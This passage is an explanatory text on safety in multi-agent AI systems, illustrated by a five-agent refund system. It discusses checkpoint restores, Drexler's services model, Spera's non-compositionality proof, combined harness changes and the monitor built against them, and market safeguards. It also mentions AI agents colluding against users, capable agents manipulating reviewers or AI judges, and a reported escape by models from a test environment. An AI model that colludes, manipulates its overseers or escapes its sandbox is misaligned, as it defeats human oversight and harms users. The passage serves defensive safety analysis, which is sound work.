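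One proposal is for the runtime to keep a record of authorized actions that the agent can't edit and a restore can't erase. Before allowing a restore, the runtime works out every way the task could still finish without breaking the rules, given what has already happened. If a result that the task still requires has become impossible, the runtime blocks the restore. The record must also show which requests refer to the same action. Otherwise, the runtime can't determine whether a request to "approve purchase 42" made after a restore repeats the old request or is a new one.

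In the refund system, approval 881 therefore stays used once the payment has gone out, whichever checkpoint the shop returns to. If the payment was wrong, the shop can ask the customer to return the money, but that is a new transaction and the customer may refuse. If the customer has read a mistaken email, the shop can only send a correction.

### When the world has changed

An agent can also go wrong after a perfect restore if the saved state is no longer a suitable place to start. Zhang and Liu tested this with an approved document and a newer draft that had failed a check. In all 20 runs, a rule that resumed from the newest version chose the rejected draft. The software restored the draft exactly, a model repaired it, and all 20 final files passed the check, so looking only at those files would have hidden the bad starting point. Zhang and Liu designed the cases to produce this outcome,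 so the results show that it can happen but not how often.

In another experiment, their software did not continue in any of the 24 runs where the evidence for continuing had expired or the result of an outside action was still unknown. It continued in all 12 runs where it should have. But the researchers had supplied the facts and rules, so the software didn't have to detect that anything had changed.

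In a real shop, somebody has to look for changes. While order 4417 was on hold, another employee may have refunded it by hand, or the customer may have asked for a new kettle instead. Before the payment agent acts again, the runtime should therefore:

- ask the payment service what happened to every pending operation key
- read the order record again
- check that the approval is still valid
- pass on any new messages from the customer

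The agents still have to act correctly on this new information. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill in agents using websites. They adapted 165 tasks so that the user's first request was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. A later message added, corrected or withdrew a requirement, typically 60% of the way through a run.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed 55% of the tasks in which the message added a requirement. Without the message, it met the user's final request in only 13% of them. It completed 54% of the tasks in which the message corrected a mistake, but met the final request in only 2% of them without the message. The weakest model, Mistral Large 3, completed 22% of the tasks with an added requirement.

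These figures don't show how much harm the interruption did, because the comparison runs never received the missing information. An agent with complete instructions from the start might have failed many of the same tasks. Opus's success rose from 21% with one interruption to 42% with three, but each interruption supplied something the agent needed, so the rise doesn't mean that interruptions themselves help. The models are also no longer current. Finally, the agents were still running when the message arrived, whereas a restored agent may face several changes at once.

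One failure in the study could easily happen after a restore too. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a new starting point. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route. A resumed refund agent could make the same mistake by promising the customer a new kettle while leaving the 40-dollar payment in the queue.

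## Whether safe parts add up to a safe system

All five refund agents may pass their tests, meet their contracts, stay within their budgets, and stop and resume correctly. If that were enough to make the whole system safe, the shop could check each agent once and then combine them in any way. Some researchers hope to make far more powerful AI safe in a similar way, by building it from limited parts.

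### The case for limited services

Drexler (2019) made this case at length in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Earlier studies had typically imagined a superintelligent system as one agent that pursues its own goals and keeps rewriting itself. Drexler proposed that a large collection of services could do the same work, a model he called comprehensive AI services. One service might translate texts, another design aircraft and a third look for flaws in the designs. Each would deliver a limited result within limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones on request, so the collection could eventually handle any task even though no single service could. The model allows for agents, but in a talk at EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, Drexler described them as products of the technology and not its centre.

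Translation is Drexler's example of a service that can know a great deal and still be safe. A good translator needs some knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology. But its task starts with one text and ends with another, and acquiring money or avoiding shutdown would not help it translate.

Drexler also proposed improving services separately from their use. A translation service would not change while in use. Another process would collect experience from every copy, build a new version and test it before release. Developers could test each part alone, reuse it elsewhere or replace it. They could limit what information it receives, how long it keeps that information and how much computing power it uses. They could also have some services propose plans and others independently check them for faults.

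Developers of today's agents use many of these methods, but one of Drexler's safeguards has largely disappeared. He expected developers to remove abilities that a service didn't need, because those abilities cost money. An efficient translation system would be unable to plan a vehicle's route. Today the same language model can do both. If all five refund agents use such a model, only instructions and permissions limit the payment agent to its task, and the runtime can enforce only the permissions.

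### Objections to the services model

A single general agent might be cheaper than a collection of services because its developers wouldn't have to design many separate parts and the connections between them. Some of the most striking advances in AI came from training one network on a whole task.

Drexler replied that engineers usually build complex systems by combining existing parts, so they avoid the extra work of dividing up a universal system. He also saw little reason to train one system for both driving and conversation, which need different data and different measures of success. A part that has learned from many settings can do better than one that has learned from a single task. For example, children often chase balls on playgrounds but rarely into the road, so a system that has seen only roads may not expect a child to run after a ball.

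General language models have weakened the argument for training separate systems, because one model now handles conversation, programming and much else. Drexler also argued that services could do anything a general agent could. This is true almost by definition, since he included every possible service, even one that coordinates all the others, but it doesn't show that the services would be as cheap as a general agent. He thought people would probably build general agents anyway unless someone actively prevented it, and that advanced services would make them easier to build.

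Another objection is that a collection of services might itself act as one agent, as a company can pursue a goal that none of its employees has. Decision theory seems to support this worry, because an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximizing a single quantity, its utility. But a group of such agents need not have consistent preferences, for example when it decides by majority vote.

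| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refund | Replacement | Voucher |
| B | Replacement | Voucher | Refund |
| C | Voucher | Refund | Replacement |

Two of the three prefer a refund to a replacement, two prefer a replacement to a voucher, and two prefer a voucher to a refund. The group's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can describe them.

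Drexler made the same general point and added three practical ones. Services can have opposing jobs, such as proposing and criticizing. A service that always gives the same output for the same input can't bargain with other services or adapt to their plans. And users can consult one service about another, which they couldn't do if the collection were a single agent.

This shows that a collection of services doesn't have to act as one agent, but it still might. Drexler conceded that developers could combine services into a general agent, and that risky behaviour of this kind could emerge without anyone intending it. He expected harmful interactions between services to be routine, and wrote that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents". In the refund system, a small example, the orchestrator uses the other four agents to reach its goal of closing the case, so to a customer the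 five are effectively one agent.

### How two safe agents can be unsafe together

A group can do harm that none of its members could do alone, even if the group has no goals of its own. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof of this. In the refund system, the records agent can read private customer data but can't send anything outside the shop, while the message-writing agent can send text to anyone but can't read the database. Neither can disclose private data alone, but together they can, for example if the records agent's report includes another customer's address and the orchestrator passes the whole report to the message-writing agent.

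Spera describes a system by its capabilities and by rules for how they combine. A rule *S* → *T* means that a system with every capability in *S* also has those in *T*. The closure of a set of capabilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is the smallest set that contains *A* and to which no rule can add anything. We compute it by starting with *A* and applying the rules until they add nothing new.

Let *r* be reading private records, *p* publishing text and *d* disclosing the records. The only rule is {*r*, *p*} → {*d*}.

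| Agents | Starting set | Does the rule apply? | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent | {*r*} | No, *p* is missing | {*r*} |
| Message-writing agent | {*p*} | No, *r* is missing | {*p*} |
| Both | {*r*, *p*} | Yes | {*r*, *p*, *d*} |

Spera calls a set of capabilities safe if its closure, meaning everything reachable from it, contains nothing forbidden. If *d* is forbidden and can be reached only from *r* and *p* together, then {*r*} and {*p*} are both safe but {*r*, *p*} is not, which proves that two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one. This can happen only if some rule has at least two conditions. If every rule had only one, one of the two agents could already reach any capability they could reach together, and checking them separately would be enough.

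In larger systems the calculation can take several rounds. In one of Spera's examples, a travel-booking system starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and reading the customer's profile. Five rounds of applying the rules add ten more. The last one added is offering a discounted package, which first requires a flight, a hotel and insurance.

The mathematics is simple, and Spera says it isn't new. Logicians have studied rules of the form "if *a* and *b*, then *c*" since at least the 1970s, and security researchers have long known that people can combine harmless permissions to gain forbidden access. Spera's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents.

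Spera looked for such joint dependencies in 900 recorded runs from two benchmarks in which models use several tools, and found at least one in 383 runs (42.6%). The share was 47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other. Most joint dependencies are probably harmless, as when a price comparison needs both a flight search and a hotel search, so 42.6% is not the share of runs that were dangerous. The figure is also uncertain, because a program inferred the dependencies in the benchmark with the higher share. Two people labelled a tenth of those runs and mostly agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa = 0.81), but their agreement doesn't show how often the program was right.

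### Whether better components can help

Spera claims that better component design can't fix this failure, which is correct if "better" means more reliable. A records agent that never misreads an order and a message-writing agent that never misspells a word can still leak an address when they work together.

But a component can also be improved by limiting what it can do. Suppose the shop replaces the email tool with one that accepts only an order number, an amount and one of ten approved texts, and takes the address from the order. The message-writing agent now has a weaker capability, *p*′, instead of *p*. No rule leads from {*r*, *p*′} to *d*, so the closure is just {*r*, *p*′}, and changing one component has removed the failure. Spera's theorem rules out the narrower approach of checking only that each component is harmless alone and then combining them freely.

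The shop can also check the combined set. A program tracks how many of each rule's conditions are still missing and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. The work grows only in proportion to the number of capabilities and the total length of the rules, so the shop can repeat the check every time it adds a tool. It can also keep a list of the smallest dangerous combinations, here just {*r*, *p*}, and reject any group of agents that together have all the capabilities in any listed combination.

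This check is too strict for the refund system, which has to read orders and send emails. It assumes that a capability held by one agent is available to the whole group. A more precise model adds a third condition *c*, that private text can get from the records agent to the message-writing agent:

{*r*, *p*, *c*} → {*d*}

Without *c*, the closure of {*r*, *p*} is {*r*, *p*}, and the shop can use both agents. Removing *c* takes care because the orchestrator reads from one agent and writes to the other, even though the two never exchange messages directly. The runtime would have to keep private fields out of the orchestrator's context or remove them from its messages. A notes file that all the agents share would bring *c* back.

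Stronger contracts can achieve the same result. The records agent's runtime could guarantee to label every private field, and the email tool could guarantee never to send a labelled field to anyone but the customer it belongs to. Spera's theorem is consistent with the assume-guarantee rules for combining contracts, because those rules require developers to check that the parts fit together.

All these remedies require knowing the dependencies between capabilities. If nobody writes down that *r* and *p* together allow *d*, the closure of {*r*, *p*} looks safe and the check passes. A system with 30 capabilities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, too many for people to examine one by one. Language models make the list of dependencies harder to keep current, because an update can give every agent abilities that nobody had considered. The check also treats each capability as present or absent,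 while a real agent may succeed at a task only once in a thousand attempts.

### Approved changes that fail in combination

Unknown dependencies can also arise inside a single agent. Some agents improve by changing the text and software around the model, such as stored memories, prompts, saved procedures and tools. Developers may check each change before accepting it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, tested whether changes that are safe alone are still safe when combined.

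In their introductory example, a standing rule lets members of a certain group use the bank accounts the agent knows about. One change to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and another change stores a bank account in the agent's memory. Bob can use the account only after both changes, because with the first alone there is no account to use, and with the second alone he isn't in the group.

The researchers used existing self-improvement methods to produce changes for an agent running the model Qwen3-32B. Nobody designed the changes to cause harm. For each pair of changes to different parts of the agent, they ran the same request on four versions of the agent: the original, one with only the first change, one with only the second, and one with both. They considered only pairs where the original agent was safe and each change alone kept it safe and useful. They counted a pair as a failure if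 the two changes together caused a violation and the trace showed that the violation came from the combination.

They also tested changes in groups of three, trying all eight combinations of applying or omitting each change. A group counted as a failure only if the agent was unsafe with all three changes and safe with the other seven combinations.

| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Pairs that qualified | Pairs that failed | Triples that qualified | Triples that failed |
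|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | – | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

A set of tests can cover every pair of changes, as the six versions of the refund system do for prompts and models, and still miss all 18 failures among triples.

The rates depend heavily on which combinations the researchers tested. Agent Security Bench covered a broad range of tasks, while the AgentDojo tests concentrated on tasks where the changes were more likely to interact. Two failures among 11 pairs are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 52%. The experiments therefore show that such failures occur without an attacker, but not how often a typical agent would have them. Checking changes individually was still useful. In AgentDojo, 443 of the 600 pairs didn't qualify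 because the original agent or one of the single changes had already failed a safety or usefulness check.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. If an agent has ten memories, ten prompts or procedures, and ten tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine two or three items of different types:

3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300

One more tool adds another 120. Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that keeps a map of items that might interact. After each change, a language model helps predict new interactions involving the changed item. During a run, the monitor checks a combination only once the agent has used every item in it, and before the resulting action takes effect. With the monitor, the failure rate was at most 1.27% on each benchmark, and only 20–34% of actions needed a check. The monitor can check only the dependencies it recognizes, but the developer no longer has to list every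 one in advance.

### When failures coincide

Parts can also be unsafe together because they are too similar. Checks that use the same model can miss the same errors, so adding more of them may not help much. Testing each check separately can't reveal this, because each may miss 10% of wrong payments whether or not they all miss the same ones. The shop has to give all the checks the same wrong payments and count how many get past every check.

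Sharing a model can also make separate businesses fail on the same day. Suppose 100 shops each have a 1% chance of a serious refund failure on any given day. On average, one shop fails per day, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more shops fail on the same day is less than one in a million. But if all the shops use one model and fail only when its provider releases a faulty update, all 100 fail on one day in 100. A payment company that can help one shop recover its money may be unable to help 100 at once.

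Similar agents may also find it easier to cooperate against the people who use them. Drexler lists conditions that favour such collusion, including a small number of systems, similar histories and goals, and repeated decisions that all of them can observe. Collusion is harder when one system's refusal to take part can ruin the plan. He concludes that developers could readily prevent collusion by using varied proposers and critics, giving each only the information it needs, and starting each task without memories of earlier ones.

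That conclusion depends on real variety, which agent systems often lack. The refund system has only five agents, perhaps all running the same model, and they repeat the same job 400 times a day. They won't necessarily collude, but the shop can't count on Drexler's safeguards. Using models from several companies would help only partly, since their errors overlap too. A payment limit in ordinary code is a more independent check because it doesn't use a language model.

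### Risks from large groups of agents

Developers can at least examine the refund system as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues consider much larger networks, in which agents with different owners trade services and nobody has designed the whole. They build on Drexler's model and argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in such a network rather than in a single system. In their example, one agent needs a financial report. It has a second agent find news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends, then combines the results. The group can produce a report that none of the four could produce alone.

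It might be hard to notice a network of agents developing general abilities, because the network has no release date and nobody tests it as one product. The researchers suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems beyond any member's ability, and for clusters of agents that form lasting, close connections. Single agents have become much more capable since they wrote the paper, so general abilities may not appear in a group first. Harmful group behaviour is a danger whether or not they do.

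A multi-agent system can behave harmfully even when every agent follows its instructions. Economists have shown that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by reacting to the market, without exchanging messages. Testing one program on its own would not reveal the problem. It is also hard to decide who is responsible when many agents contribute to a harm.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose rules for the market in which the agents operate. Besides the automatic slowdowns and pauses they propose for stopping agents, these include:

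| Proposal | How it would work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with gateways | Agents reach outside data and services only through approved, monitored connections | Every useful connection is also a possible way out |
| Separate areas | An agent that runs code can't directly call one that reads data | Requests between areas take longer |
| Identity | Each agent has an identifier that nobody can forge, linked to its legal owner | Someone has to run the register |
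| Deposits | An agent puts up money before a risky task and loses it for malicious or negligent behaviour | The AI system that judges the behaviour may be open to manipulation |
| Charges for harm to others | An agent pays more to add text to a shared database if the text mostly repeats what is there | Repetition is sometimes useful |
| Safety certificates | Certified agents can charge higher prices, which helps cover the cost of safety checks | It is hard to estimate risks in advance |
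| Secret warning levels | Agents don't know which measurements trigger an investigation | Honest owners can't tell what to avoid either |

Separate areas directly address the problem of the records agent and the message-writing agent by limiting which capabilities can combine. People can also inspect the gateways. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable system, because overseers can see messages and payments between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a model. The services Drexler argues for have the same advantage.

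However, the sandbox only works if agents cannot escape it. OpenAI (2026) reports that, before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, its models escaped a test environment meant to isolate them. Requiring people to approve every important action would add protection, but a busy market could produce far more requests than reviewers could read, and capable agents might learn to manipulate the reviewers.

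Because any one measure can fail, Tomašev and colleagues combine four layers: market rules, safety standards for individual agents, monitoring, and external regulation. They note that the layers give robust protection only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. But several layers would rely on AI models to judge whether agents had kept their agreements, watch for suspicious patterns and search for weaknesses. If these were copies of the model that runs the agents, one blind spot could defeat several layers at once.

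Central control is another shared weakness. A company or group of agents that took over the identity register and the monitoring system could disable several protections or turn them against other participants. A shop that joined such a market could choose a different model for its own checks and set payment limits in code, but it would have to trust the market's operator with the other protections.
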